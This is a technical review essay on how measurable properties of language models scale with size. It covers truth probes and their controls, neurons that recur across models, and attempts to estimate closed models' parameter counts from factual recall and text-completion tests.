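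The probe itself can also contribute to the result. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns that a large probe may learn the task instead of revealing what the model has already computed. CC++ has more weights when it is used on a larger model, from about 21,500 at 0.5 billion parameters to 655,000 at 72 billion. But adding a hidden layer to the last-token probe made almost no difference to its AUROC, which counts against this explanation. The truth task also tests the probe on kinds of fact that were absent from its training, so memorising individual facts wouldn't help.

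Larger models also have wider layers, which give a probe more numbers to work with. Wu and Wei compared how well several measures of size predicted CC++'s error, leaving out one model at a time. Layer width did almost as well as parameter count across the six tasks, and better on the truth task alone. The number of layers was a worse predictor in both cases. Their data therefore can't separate the effect of more parameters from that of wider layers.

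Widening a network can make a property easier for a probe to detect, even if the network has no use for that property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. It had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. When they varied the network's width from 10 to 600 units, accuracy on the task stayed about the same, but the probe did better on the wider networks. These networks were far simpler than language models, but if the same thing happens in language models, probe error could fall with size even for properties that the models never use.

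A control would help rule this out. *Excess Separability* (2026) stresses that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a stated control, such as the same probe trained on randomised labels. Wu and Wei ran no such control. Their minimal pairs remove many, but not all, cues from the wording. For statements about people's given names, a classifier that read one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85 on the truth test, because the spelling often reveals the answer. For a scaling claim, a useful control would be an irrelevant property measured in the same models. If its error fell just as steeply with model size, the slope on the truth task would be little evidence about truth in particular.

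Even a well-controlled probe may read information that has little effect on the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested how much this matters for a truth probe on the tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They told the model to give false answers to true-or-false questions, then split its activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of many separate components. They ranked the features once by how closely they matched the probe's direction and once by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

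Tiwari and colleagues then removed features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1%. The gap between the first two was smaller (12% against 8.5%) when they ranked the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. Features that matter mainly to the probe therefore affect behaviour, but less than features that rank high on both lists. A probe could improve by picking up more of them without any change in how much the model relies on truth.

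*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined a vision model that counts objects. In the model's middle layers, activations at the objects' positions affected the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could easily read the count from the activations at those positions, but changing them had no effect on the answer.

A truth probe may also detect different features as models grow. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared three sizes of Llama 2 on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". The 13-billion-parameter model separated true from false, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller". Only the 70-billion-parameter model had a common direction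 for both. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise found consistent truth directions only in more capable models, and left open whether the models use them. Probe error could therefore follow a smooth curve across model sizes even if the probe relies on different features at different sizes.

How researchers train the probe matters too. Marks and Tegmark found that the difference between the average activations for true and false statements classified about as well as a direction from logistic regression, the method behind the last-token probe, but shifting activations along the difference of averages changed the model's answers more. Two probes with nearly the same error can thus differ in how much their directions affect the model's answers. To learn whether larger models rely more on truth, researchers would have to repeat such interventions at every size and plot the change in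 behaviour against N.

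## Neurons that recur across models: R² near 0.99, with control tests

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, fitted power laws to the number of neurons in one model that have a counterpart in another, separately trained model. They called these Rosetta neurons. Unlike probing, counting them doesn't require choosing a property in advance. The fits have R² values around 0.99, and the researchers also ran the kind of control tests that were missing from Wu and Wei's study of probes.

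### From two models to one point

A neuron here is one of the numbers in the middle of a feed-forward layer, a component that every block of a language model contains. The models in the study have between about 40,000 and 2 million neurons. To find the ones that two language models share, Dravid and colleagues follow four steps:

1. Run the same 10 million tokens of text through both models and record the activation of every neuron.
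2. Align the two records. The models split text into tokens differently, so the text is cut only where both have a token boundary, and each neuron's activations are averaged within each piece.
3. Calculate the correlation, across all the pieces, between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other.
4. Keep a pair of neurons only if each is the other's closest match, meaning the one with the highest correlation.

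Each curve compares two model families, and each point on it compares one model from each family, of roughly the same size. The point's height is the number of matching neuron pairs, and its horizontal position is the average number of neurons in the two models. The curve for Pythia and OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, has three points, for models with about 0.15, 0.4 and 1.5 billion parameters. At the smallest size, 2,672 of Pythia's 36,864 neurons (7.2%) have a counterpart in GPT-2.

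For the curves that combine three families, Dravid and colleagues count only neurons that have a counterpart in both of the other models. For vision, they match image generators with image-recognition models, using 50,000 generated images instead of text.

### Exponents between 0.5 and 0.7

The fitted law is K = c·M^b, where K is the number of Rosetta neurons and M is the total number of neurons. The exponent b is between about 0.5 and 0.7 for language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. Larger models therefore have more Rosetta neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total. For example, if b is 0.6 and Rosetta neurons make up 7.2% of a model with 36,864 neurons, they would make up 1.5% of a model with 2 million.

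The exponents would be lower if model size were measured in parameters instead of neurons. As parameters increase 300-fold, from 100 million to 30 billion, the number of neurons grows only about 50-fold. An exponent of 0.6 in neurons is therefore about 0.4 in parameters, so a model with ten times the parameters would have about 2.6 times as many Rosetta neurons.

The appendix lists the models used in each fit. The five language curves have 5, 6, 3, 3 and 4 points, and the five vision curves have 3, 5, 5, 5 and 3 points. The table applies the earlier formulas to an exponent of 0.6 and an R² of 0.99.

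| Points in the fit | Number of fits | Chance of R² above 0.99 with unrelated data | 95% interval for the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6% | −0.17 to 1.37 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.04% | 0.49 to 0.71 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.004% | 0.52 to 0.68 |

An exponent of 1 would mean that the same share of neurons recurs at every size. The fits with four or more points rule this out, but a three-point fit can't on its own, even with an R² of 0.99. All ten exponents fall in the same narrow range, which would be surprising if the three-point fits were mostly noise. But several curves reuse the same models, so the ten results aren't independent.

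With so few points, the exponent also depends on the choice of M. The largest GPT-2 model has 307,200 neurons, and Pythia 1.4B, the model it is paired with, has 196,608. If the exponent for this curve were 0.60 with M as the average of the two counts, it would be 0.68 with M as the smaller count, which is also the upper limit on the number of neuron pairs.

The exponent could also change with model size even though R² is high. If it fell steadily from 0.7 to 0.5 over a 50-fold range of sizes, a straight line through six evenly spaced points would still have an R² of 0.998. Dravid and colleagues fit all the sizes together, so unlike Wu and Wei, they have no forecasts for larger models that could reveal such a change.

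The law doesn't hold for DINOv3, a family of vision models from Meta. Its counts don't rise steadily with size, although those for its predecessor DINOv2 do. DINOv3's training includes an extra constraint that keeps some statistics of its activations close to their values from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how its neurons are organised. They report the failure in an appendix, but the R² values around 0.99 describe only the families that fit. They conclude that the scaling depends on data, architecture, optimisation and training objective, so a larger M doesn't guarantee more Rosetta neurons.

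### Counts and shares

Counts of a model's parts tend to rise with size almost by construction. If 5% of the neurons in every model were Rosetta neurons (those that recur across models), a model with ten times as many neurons would have ten times as many Rosetta neurons. The counts would fit a power law perfectly, with an exponent of 1, even though the share of Rosetta neurons never changed. The result is therefore informative only in how far the exponent is from 1, and a high R² for the count can hide uncertainty about that difference.

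Dividing by M shows why. If

log K = log c + b·log M + e,

where e is the random error, then the share of neurons that recur, K/M, follows

log(K/M) = log c + (b − 1)·log M + e.

The errors are identical, but the slope is now b − 1. The earlier formula for R² in terms of the slope, with V for the variance of log M, gives

R²(count) = b²V / (b²V + σ²)

R²(share) = (1 − b)²V / ((1 − b)²V + σ²).

Solving the first equation for σ²/V and substituting it into the second gives

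R²(share) = 1 / (1 + (b/(1 − b))²·(1/R²(count) − 1)).

For an R² of 0.99 in the count, the results are:

| Exponent of the count | Exponent of the share | R² of the share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.98 |
| 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.22 |

The exponents Dravid and colleagues found are far enough from 1 that the share of neurons that recur across models follows a power law almost as closely as the number does. If the exponent had been 0.95, the same R² of 0.99 would have come almost entirely from larger models having more neurons.

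This happened with the power law for the economic output of cities, which has an exponent of about 1.12. Shalizi (2011), in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, refitted the data for 366 American metropolitan areas and got an R² of 0.96 for total output but only 0.24 for output per person. The formula above gives 0.22 because the published figures are rounded. Shalizi also calculated that total output would have had an R² of 0.94 even if output per person had been unrelated to population.

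*The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013) defends the use of totals, arguing that totals are observed and per-person rates are constructed from them. Either choice works for estimating the exponent, because subtracting 1 from the exponent for totals gives the exponent for rates. The choice matters when someone uses R² as evidence that size explains the property.

### Untrained networks and scrambled inputs

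A larger model also offers more candidates for each match, so some pairs could arise by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports a related problem in measures of how similarly two networks represent the same data. Making the networks wider or deeper can alone raise the scores. After a correction based on shuffled data, the apparent tendency of networks to become more alike largely disappeared for measures that compare whole representations, but agreement about which examples are close neighbours remained.

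The matching rule for Rosetta neurons could be especially vulnerable to chance matches, because it sets no minimum correlation. Suppose two models have M neurons each and all the correlations between them are independent random numbers. A pair is a mutual closest match if its correlation is the highest of the 2M − 1 that involve either neuron, which has a probability of 1/(2M − 1). There are M² possible pairs, so about M/2 of them would match, and about half of each model's neurons would count as shared. The count would therefore be roughly proportional to M, which is a power law with an exponent of 1.

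Dravid and colleagues ran two tests for chance matches. They first applied the procedure to untrained networks with random weights, using three random seeds. This gave very few matches and no systematic trend with size. They then shuffled the text positions for one model in each pair of trained models. Each neuron kept its activation values, but they no longer lined up with the other model's. About 20 to 100 matches remained, again with no clear trend, compared with 2,672 matches without shuffling for the smallest Pythia and GPT-2 models.

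These numbers are far below M/2, so chance correlations between real neurons can't be independent. One likely reason is that a few neurons with extreme activations are the closest match for many others, which leaves few mutual pairs. Whatever the reason, the tests show that the matches depend on training and on both models receiving the same text.

However, scrambling removes every kind of agreement at once. Even two neurons that share only a weak response to line breaks would stop matching. A milder test would shuffle positions only among similar tokens, which would preserve such broad similarities and remove only the finer agreement.

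### Pythia models with tokens held equal

Besides chance matches, differences in training could explain the trend, since training affects what neurons respond to. Dravid and colleagues examined this with Pythia models trained from two random seeds. They matched neurons between the two seeds at five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and at seven stages of training. They then fitted exponents with the number of training tokens held equal, so the larger models can't have higher counts because they trained on more text. Width and depth still change along with size, however.

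The controlled range is narrow. The largest model is 29 times the size of the smallest, and only the two largest sizes, 160 and 410 million parameters, overlap with the main language curves, which continue to models about 70 times larger. The controlled range stops at 410 million because the extra seeds come from *PolyPythias*, a set of training runs that van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released for research on how much training results vary. Computing costs kept them from training larger models.

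The seven stages also provide less evidence than seven separate experiments, because they come from the same ten training runs. Each fit has five points, and each point comes from a single pair of seeds. The released set has ten seeds per size, enough for 45 pairs, so researchers could measure how much the count varies by chance. That variation may matter most at the largest size, which has high leverage on the fit. Van der Wal and colleagues found only two outliers among their 50 runs, both at 410 million parameters.

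Models of different sizes also develop differently when trained on the same amount of text. Between 10,000 and 100,000 training steps, van der Wal and colleagues saw accuracy drop at every size except 410 million parameters, and most in the smallest models. If the small models also lose Rosetta neurons during this period, the exponent will be steeper late in training than earlier. Comparing exponents across training stages is therefore more informative than looking only at the finished models.

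### A mechanism for the exponent

Dravid and colleagues also offer a theory of why the count should follow a power law. A model has to represent many features, such as "this text is JavaScript" or "the last word was a number". It has more features than neurons, so most features share neurons, an arrangement called superposition. A few important features each dominate a neuron. The theory assumes that features have the same order of importance in separately trained models, but that each model combines the less important ones differently within its neurons. If so, only neurons dominated by one feature will have a counterpart in another model.

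The rest is a problem of dividing up a limited resource:

1. Rank the features by importance, so that the feature with rank r has importance w = C·r^−β, with β greater than 1.
2. Let s be a feature's isolation, which compares its signal in its best neuron with everything else in that neuron. Isolating a feature is worth w·log(1 + s), so each further improvement helps less.
3. The isolation of all features together can't exceed a budget proportional to M.
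4. In the best allocation, a little more isolation is worth the same for every feature that receives any. This makes w/(1 + s) a constant, so s = (r₀/r)^β − 1 up to some rank r₀, and zero for all less important features.
5. Adding up s over the ranks gives a total that grows as r₀^β. The budget grows as M, so r₀ grows as M^(1/β).
6. A feature counts as a Rosetta neuron if s is above a fixed threshold. The number of such features is a fixed fraction of r₀, so K also grows as M^(1/β).

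The exponent b is therefore 1/β, and the measured values of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. But the theory assumes only that β is above 1, so any exponent between 0 and 1 would fit. If β were measured independently, from how quickly the importance of features declines, the theory would predict a specific exponent.

Dravid and colleagues checked the theory in a simulation and recovered exponents close to 1/β. They built the simulated activations from the theory's own solution, so this confirms that the matching procedure can detect the predicted pattern but isn't evidence that real models follow it.

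They did test another of the theory's predictions on real models. As M grows, the features that already have their own neurons should become even better isolated, while the remaining neurons stay mixed. Average isolation among Rosetta neurons should grow as M^(1 − b), or nearly fivefold for a 50-fold increase in M if b is 0.6. Isolation can't be measured directly in a real model, so they used proxies for how selective a neuron is.

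For language models, the proxy was how strongly a neuron's effect on the output concentrates on a few tokens. This concentration rose with model size for Rosetta neurons in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5. In Pythia and OPT, where the comparison is clearest, it stayed near zero for other neurons. For vision models, GPT-5.4 judged whether the 20 images that activated a neuron most had a single feature in common. The share of neurons that passed this test rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and fell for the rest. To check these judgments, Dravid and colleagues had GPT-5.4 predict which new images would activate a neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

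These tests use new measurements, but mostly on the same models and matches as the original fits. The proxies aren't on the same scale as isolation, so the tests check only the direction of the prediction, and the predicted exponent of 1 − b remains untested.

Part of the rise could also be a selection effect. Rosetta neurons make up a smaller share of the total in larger models, so if matching favours selective neurons, the group's average selectivity could rise even if the overall mix of neurons stayed the same. Comparing the most selective 1% of neurons at every size would avoid this. The results for vision suggest that selection doesn't explain all of the rise, since it wouldn't make the other neurons less selective.

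Two further results agree with the theory's account of which features get their own neurons. Rosetta neurons respond to code and mathematics more often in larger Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, as expected if less common features get their own neurons only at larger sizes. In the smallest Pythia model on the main curves, switching off all 2,672 Rosetta neurons damaged text prediction much more than switching off the same number of other neurons from the same layers. This fits the assumption that important features come first, but the test covered only one model size.

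The main weakness is that the theory and the experiments define a Rosetta neuron differently. The theory requires an isolation above 1, which under its assumptions means a correlation above 0.5 between the two neurons. The experiments accept any two neurons that are each other's closest match. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used a stricter rule in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They compared models that differed only in their random seed, and required a neuron's best correlations to exceed those from a randomly mixed baseline by more than 0.5 on average. Only 1.26% of neurons in Pythia 160M passed, compared with the 7.2% that Dravid and colleagues matched between Pythia and GPT-2. Many Rosetta neurons may therefore be too weakly correlated to meet the theory's definition.

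According to the theory, a stricter threshold should lower the constant c but leave the exponent unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues report too few counts to settle whether it does. In the small GPT-2 model, 4.16% of neurons, or about 1,530, counted as universal. The medium one has 2.7 times as many neurons, but only 1,253 were universal. Pythia 160M has as many neurons as the small GPT-2, but only about 460 were universal. From Pythia 160M to the medium GPT-2, the number of universal neurons grows almost exactly in proportion to the total, which is an exponent of about 1. Gurnee and colleagues considered the small GPT-2 an outlier and left the effect of size open. Repeating Dravid and colleagues' counts with several minimum correlations would show whether the exponent of 0.5 to 0.7 depends on including the weak matches.

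## Factual recall: similar R², very different size estimates

Larger models also know more facts, so researchers have used factual recall to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. In April 2026, Li used a fit (R² = 0.917) to 89 open models to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Soon afterwards, two researchers reran Li's code with a different scoring rule and fewer questions, and got about 1.5 trillion.

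### How many parameters a fact needs

The method starts from the limit on how much a model can store. A model can't infer a university's founding year from other knowledge, so it has to store the year. If about 500 years are plausible, storing one takes log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits.

For the capacity of a parameter, Li cites two earlier results. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025, a different Li) trained models on invented facts and found that they stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Morris and colleagues (2025) separated what a model had memorised from the general patterns it had learned, and found about 3.6 bits per parameter in GPT-style models. A model that stores F facts of h bits each therefore needs at least

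N = F·h/c

parameters, where c is the number of bits per parameter. Using 3.6 for c instead of 2 lowers this minimum by 44%.

The limit alone is almost no help in estimating a particular model's size, because nobody can count all the facts the model stores. At 9 bits each, the answers to all 1,400 questions in Li's test would fit into 6,300 parameters. Getting from a test score to an estimate of trillions of parameters depends entirely on a curve fitted to models of known size.

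### Seven tiers and a straight line

The test has seven tiers of 200 questions. One question in the first tier asks for the capital of Norway, and one in the last asks which body of water a minor river in northern Russia flows into. Many of the harder questions ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work.

Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six "landmark" models. Five are open models with 0.5, 7.6, 32, 235 and about 1,000 billion parameters, and the sixth is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question went into the tier of the smallest landmark that answered it correctly, or into tier 7 if none did. Li dropped questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong.

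A correct answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, with half a point for partly correct answers about researchers. The overall accuracy, A, is the average of the seven tier scores. For the 89 open models, which range from 0.135 to 1,600 billion parameters, the log-linear fit is

A = 0.132 + 0.147·log₁₀N,

with N in billions.

The sorting helps to produce this line. If each open landmark answered every question up to its own tier and refused the rest, the five landmarks would score 1/7, 2/7, 3/7, 4/7 and 5/7, and a line through these points would have a slope of 0.174 and an R² of 0.99. Landmarks of other sizes would have given a different slope, so the slope partly reflects how Li built the test.

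The other 84 models were not used in the sorting and still lie close to the line, so the association is not an artefact of the sorting. Li also found an R² of 0.904 for ten models on SimpleQA, a factual test built without these landmarks.

### Inverting the fit

Solving the equation for N gives

N = 10^((A − 0.132)/0.147).

GPT-5.5 scored 71.9%, so the calculation runs as follows:

1. Subtract the intercept: 0.719 − 0.132 = 0.587.
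2. Divide by the slope: 0.587/0.147 = 3.993.
3. Raise 10 to that power: 10^3.993 ≈ 9,800 billion.

The small difference from Li's 9.7 trillion comes from rounding the constants. Estimated size grows exponentially with the score, so each percentage point of accuracy raises the estimate by 17%.

The slope matters even more. In the table below, only the slope of the line changes. Its value stays fixed at 15 billion parameters, the midpoint of the calibration range on a logarithmic scale.

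| Slope | Predicted accuracy at 1.6 trillion | Size estimated from a score of 71.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.137 | 58% | 16 trillion |
| 0.147 | 60% | 9.8 trillion |
| 0.157 | 62% | 6.5 trillion |
| 0.177 | 66% | 3.3 trillion |

Changing the slope by 0.01 moves the fitted line by two percentage points at the largest open model, which is half the typical scatter of models around the line, but it moves the size estimate for GPT-5.5 by several trillion parameters. Random scatter alone leaves the slope uncertain by about ±0.009 (95% interval).

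Li gives a 90% prediction interval of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. The interval is valid only if the scoring rule is correct, the line continues beyond the data, and closed models scatter around it as open ones do.

### A floor under the tier scores

The two researchers who reran the code found that it raised every negative tier score to zero, although the paper allowed scores below zero.

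This floor mainly helps small models, which often guess when they don't know an answer. Li found that on the three hardest tiers, Google's smaller Gemma models gave a wrong answer instead of refusing on 89% to 97% of the questions they didn't get right. Gemma 3 4B, for example, correctly answers 98% and 79% of the questions in the first two tiers, but no more than 26% in any other. If it never refused, its overall score would be −34% without the floor and 22% with it.

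Raising the scores of small models flattens the line, so the same high score gives a larger size estimate. Without the floor and with fewer questions, the slope was about 0.28, nearly twice the published value.

The researchers had removed 131 questions, mostly because the name in the question belonged to more than one researcher or place. With both changes, R² fell to about 0.8, and the 90% prediction interval widened from a factor of 3.0 either way to a factor of 5.7. The estimate for GPT-5.5 became about 1.5 trillion parameters. They warned against treating this as a confident estimate, and presented it as evidence that the method's results depend heavily on such choices.

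Li's own checks also show that errors in the answer key can put questions in the wrong tier. When Li corrected five answers, all five questions moved from tier 7 to tier 5, because models had been losing points for giving the right answer.

The floor is defensible because any scoring rule is a convention, and a small model that guesses can't have less than zero knowledge. If the floored score better predicts the sizes of open models, that seems a good reason to use it. Removing only the floor and keeping all 1,400 questions lowers R² to 0.784.

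But this argument depends on which models are in the fit. Li later repeated the calculation using only the 37 mixture-of-experts models, which include the largest open models. In that fit, removing the floor raised R² slightly, from 0.792 to 0.802, and cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 7.8 trillion to 2.6 trillion parameters.

Other findings survived the reanalysis. Total parameters still predicted factual knowledge better than active parameters, although the typical error in estimated size differed by only 13%. More surprisingly, factual recall at a given size showed no clear improvement over time. Capability per parameter on reasoning tests has risen quickly, and if factual recall had kept pace, accuracy at a given size would have risen by 1.17 percentage points a month. Across 96 open models released between 2023 and 2026, Li found a change of −0.10 points a month (95% interval −0.31 to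 0.08). The trend stayed close to zero when the researchers refitted it with separate baselines for each developer, and again when they left out the open landmarks. This finding holds up better than the size estimates because it compares open models with one another and needs no extrapolation.

### Choosing a score by its R²

Li replied to the reanalysis with estimates for several combinations of penalty and floor. These are the results for all 89 open models, with sizes in trillions of parameters:

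| Penalty for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | R² | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Makes no difference | 0.908 | 7.6 | 15.1 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 0.920 | 8.3 | 26.7 |
| 1 (as published) | Yes | 0.917 | 8.8 | 40.8 |
| 0.5 | No | 0.878 | 3.1 | 8.6 |
| 1 | No | 0.784 | 1.9 | 6.4 |

GPT-5.5 has 8.8 trillion parameters in the published row, not 9.7 trillion, because these figures are for the model without step-by-step reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro is an extreme case. Its role as a landmark inflates its score on tier 6, so Li left it out of the paper's main list of estimates. Its estimate ranges from 15.1 to 40.8 trillion across the first three rows, even though their R² values are almost the same. The published rule gives it about 163 trillion when applied only to the questions drawn from the database Wikidata.

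Li said the scoring rule was chosen to maximize R² for the open models. Accuracy rises with size under every rule in the table, so the trend isn't just noise, but R² barely differs among the first three rules. An R² of 0.920 instead of 0.908 means that the typical error in an open model's estimated size is only about 7% smaller on a logarithmic scale. Yet choosing the rule with the higher R² nearly doubles the estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

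The rule with the highest R² also depends on which models are included. Among the five rules, a penalty of 0.5 with the floor gives the best fit across all 89 models and puts GPT-5.5 at 8.3 trillion parameters. For mixture-of-experts models alone, the same penalty without the floor fits best, with an R² of 0.826, and the estimate falls to 4.2 trillion.

Judging the rules by whether their estimates look plausible would be no better, because nobody outside the companies knows the true sizes of closed models. The two researchers tried a penalty of 0.25 and got an R² of 0.925, higher than any in the table, but the resulting sizes for closed models seemed too low to them.

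Similarly, curves that fit training loss with nearly equal errors can forecast very different losses. For factual recall, even straight-line fits give conflicting size estimates, because each scoring rule changes the data being fitted.

### Why leave-one-out checks missed the problem

Li tested the calibration by cross-validation. For each of the 89 open models, Li refitted the line to the other 88 and estimated the omitted model's size from its score. The median estimate was off by a factor of 1.59, and 87.6% of estimates were within a factor of three of the true size.

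This is good evidence that the method gives rough sizes for models like those in the sample, but much weaker evidence about GPT-5.5. When one model is left out, the remaining 88 almost always include both smaller and larger ones, so the test mostly measures interpolation. The GPT-5.5 estimate extrapolates to six times the size of the largest open model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Removing one model out of 89 also barely changes the fitted line, and every refit uses the same scoring rule, so an estimate can look stable even if it depends on that rule.

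Li notes that very few calibration models reach a trillion parameters. One of them, Kimi K2.5, has about 1 trillion, but the published fit put it at 3.1 trillion. Kimi K2.5 is also a landmark model, which inflates its score.

Tier 6 shows how much results can differ outside the range of the data. Among the open models, accuracy on this tier is almost unrelated to size, rising by only 0.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest of them, scores 1.0%, while GPT-5.5 with step-by-step reasoning, the version used for the 9.7 trillion parameter estimate, scores 43.2%.

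Each tier counts for a seventh of the total, so tier 6 adds 6.2 percentage points to that model's overall accuracy, which multiplies its size estimate from the inverted fit by 2.6. Li takes the jump as a sign that the strongest closed models have greater capacity than any open one. That may be right, but we can't tell from the open models how much size such a jump requires. Training on more text about obscure subjects could also contribute.

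A harder test would leave out all the largest models. For example, Li could have fitted the line only to models below 100 billion parameters, then used it to estimate the sizes of those above 500 billion. Wu and Wei ran a test of this kind when they forecast probe error from the three smallest Qwen2.5 models. Even if a fit passed such a test up to 1.6 trillion parameters, it might still fail at 10 trillion.

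### The revised estimates

In the reply, Li accepted that the method can't yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models, and that the paper should have given ranges. The revised paper uses 93 open models and reports bands instead of single estimates. It no longer penalizes wrong answers, so the floor no longer matters. The fit has an R² of 0.910 and a slope of 0.159, and the 90% band extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction. GPT-5.5's new score of 82.6% corresponds to a band from about 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters.

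The revised paper also shows how the central estimates change with the penalty. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | R² | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (new default) | 0.910 | 2.2 trillion | 0.54 trillion |
| 0.25 | 0.936 | 1.6 trillion | 0.76 trillion |
| 0.5 | 0.935 | 1.5 trillion | 0.92 trillion |
| 1 | 0.934 | 1.2 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
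| 2 | 0.920 | 1.3 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

The new default has the lowest R² of the five. Li prefers it because it has no penalty or floor to adjust until the answer looks right. That removes one source of bias, but the table shows that the penalty can change which model appears larger. Dropping the penalty for wrong answers favours GPT-4.1, which tends to guess when it doesn't know, over Claude Opus 4.7, which more often refuses.

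Refusals also affect the new estimates directly, because a refusal now gets the same score as a wrong answer. In the revised results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 61.6% with step-by-step reasoning and 72.6% without it. The new fit converts these scores to about 230 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters. Both modes use the same weights, so at least one of these estimates must be wrong by more than a factor of two.

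### Recalling scholarly references

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of fact, scholarly references, and found a looser relationship. The study asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. An automated system checked whether each reference existed and had the right details, and a language model judged its relevance. The two scores were multiplied to give a quality score between 0 and 1.

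Across 16 dense models from four families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, average quality rises with the logarithm of size, with an R² of 0.794. Llama models lie consistently above the line, while Gemma and Qwen models lie below it. Smith and colleagues suggest that differences in training or in the choice of data explain this, and describe their design as correlational.

These offsets would cause large errors in a size estimate. Models with the same number of parameters but different training differ in quality by up to 0.23, which is about how much quality rises with a tenfold increase in size within three of the four families (0.22 to 0.24). Using such a family's fitted line to estimate size could therefore produce estimates that differ about tenfold for two models with the same number of parameters.

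Averaging also makes the relationship look tighter than it is for any one topic. Across the 384 separate combinations of model and topic, size alone accounts for only 42% of the variance. Adding the number of published works on the topic, a proxy for how often it appears in training text, raises this to 60%. The fitted formula is

quality = σ(1.48·log₁₀N + 0.46·log₁₀S − 5.19),

where N is in billions, S is the number of works, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) keeps the result between 0 and 1. The curve is nearly straight in the middle and levels off at both ends, so a log-linear fit can work well over a limited range and fail beyond it.

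Smith and colleagues use the formula to calculate how large a model must be to reach a quality of 0.90 on a topic with only 32 published works. Their answer is about 50 trillion parameters, but the constants they report give about 33 trillion. Both figures are at least 80 times the size of the largest model in the fit, so they have the same weakness as the estimate for GPT-5.5.

The two studies also rank some models differently. In the reference test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.847, while GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.76 and 0.81. If scores rise with size, any fitted curve would give these three closed models lower size estimates than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Li's first fit estimated GPT-5 at 4.1 trillion and Claude Opus 4.6 at 5.3 trillion. Smith and colleagues call their comparisons with closed models exploratory because the companies don't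 disclose the sizes.

### Completing famous texts

Nikolić obtained the highest R² of the three studies by measuring how well models complete fragments of 37 popular texts. Each fragment is 4 to 24 tokens long, and the model must supply the next word. Using famous texts is meant to hold exposure constant, since nearly every large model has probably seen them many times in training.

For 19 dense models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, the fit has an R² of 0.950. In a leave-one-out check, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size, a better result than Li's. The method does much worse on mixture-of-experts models. Nikolić applied it to 16 open ones, and only seven estimates were within a factor of two, while fifteen were too low. Kimi K2.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro both have about 1 trillion parameters, but their estimates were 667 and 198 billion.

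Nikolić had anticipated this problem and offers only lower bounds for mixture-of-experts and closed models. One bound is half the fitted estimate, and the other is the size of the largest dense model that the target clearly outperforms. The higher of the two was below the true size for all 16 mixture-of-experts models, but it was often far too low to be informative, ranging from 11% to 86% of the true size.

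The fitted estimates for closed models, before Nikolić turns them into bounds, differ greatly from those in Li's first version:

| Model | Obscure questions (Li's method) | Famous texts (Nikolić's method) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2,200 billion | 122 billion |
| GPT-4o | 720 billion | 139 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,000 billion | 163 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5,300 billion | 866 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 billion | 99 billion |

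For GPT-4.1, the estimates differ by a factor of 18, although both calibrations have an R² above 0.9. If these are mixture-of-experts models, as many large open models are, the famous-text estimates are probably too low. That could explain much of the gap, and the lower bounds are all consistent with Li's figures. But the methods also give conflicting relative sizes for models from the same company. In Li's fit, GPT-4.1 is about twice as large as GPT-5.4, while in Nikolić's it is a quarter smaller.

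## Dimension of representations: a property that may not grow with size

Most of the properties covered so far seem to change with model size, and researchers disagree mainly about how fast. For the dimension of a model's representations, they disagree about whether it changes with size at all. Some studies find almost the same dimension in small and large models. Others find that it grows nearly in proportion to layer width D (the number of activations a layer passes on for each token). They disagree largely because "dimension" can mean two different things.

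### Intrinsic dimension and effective rank

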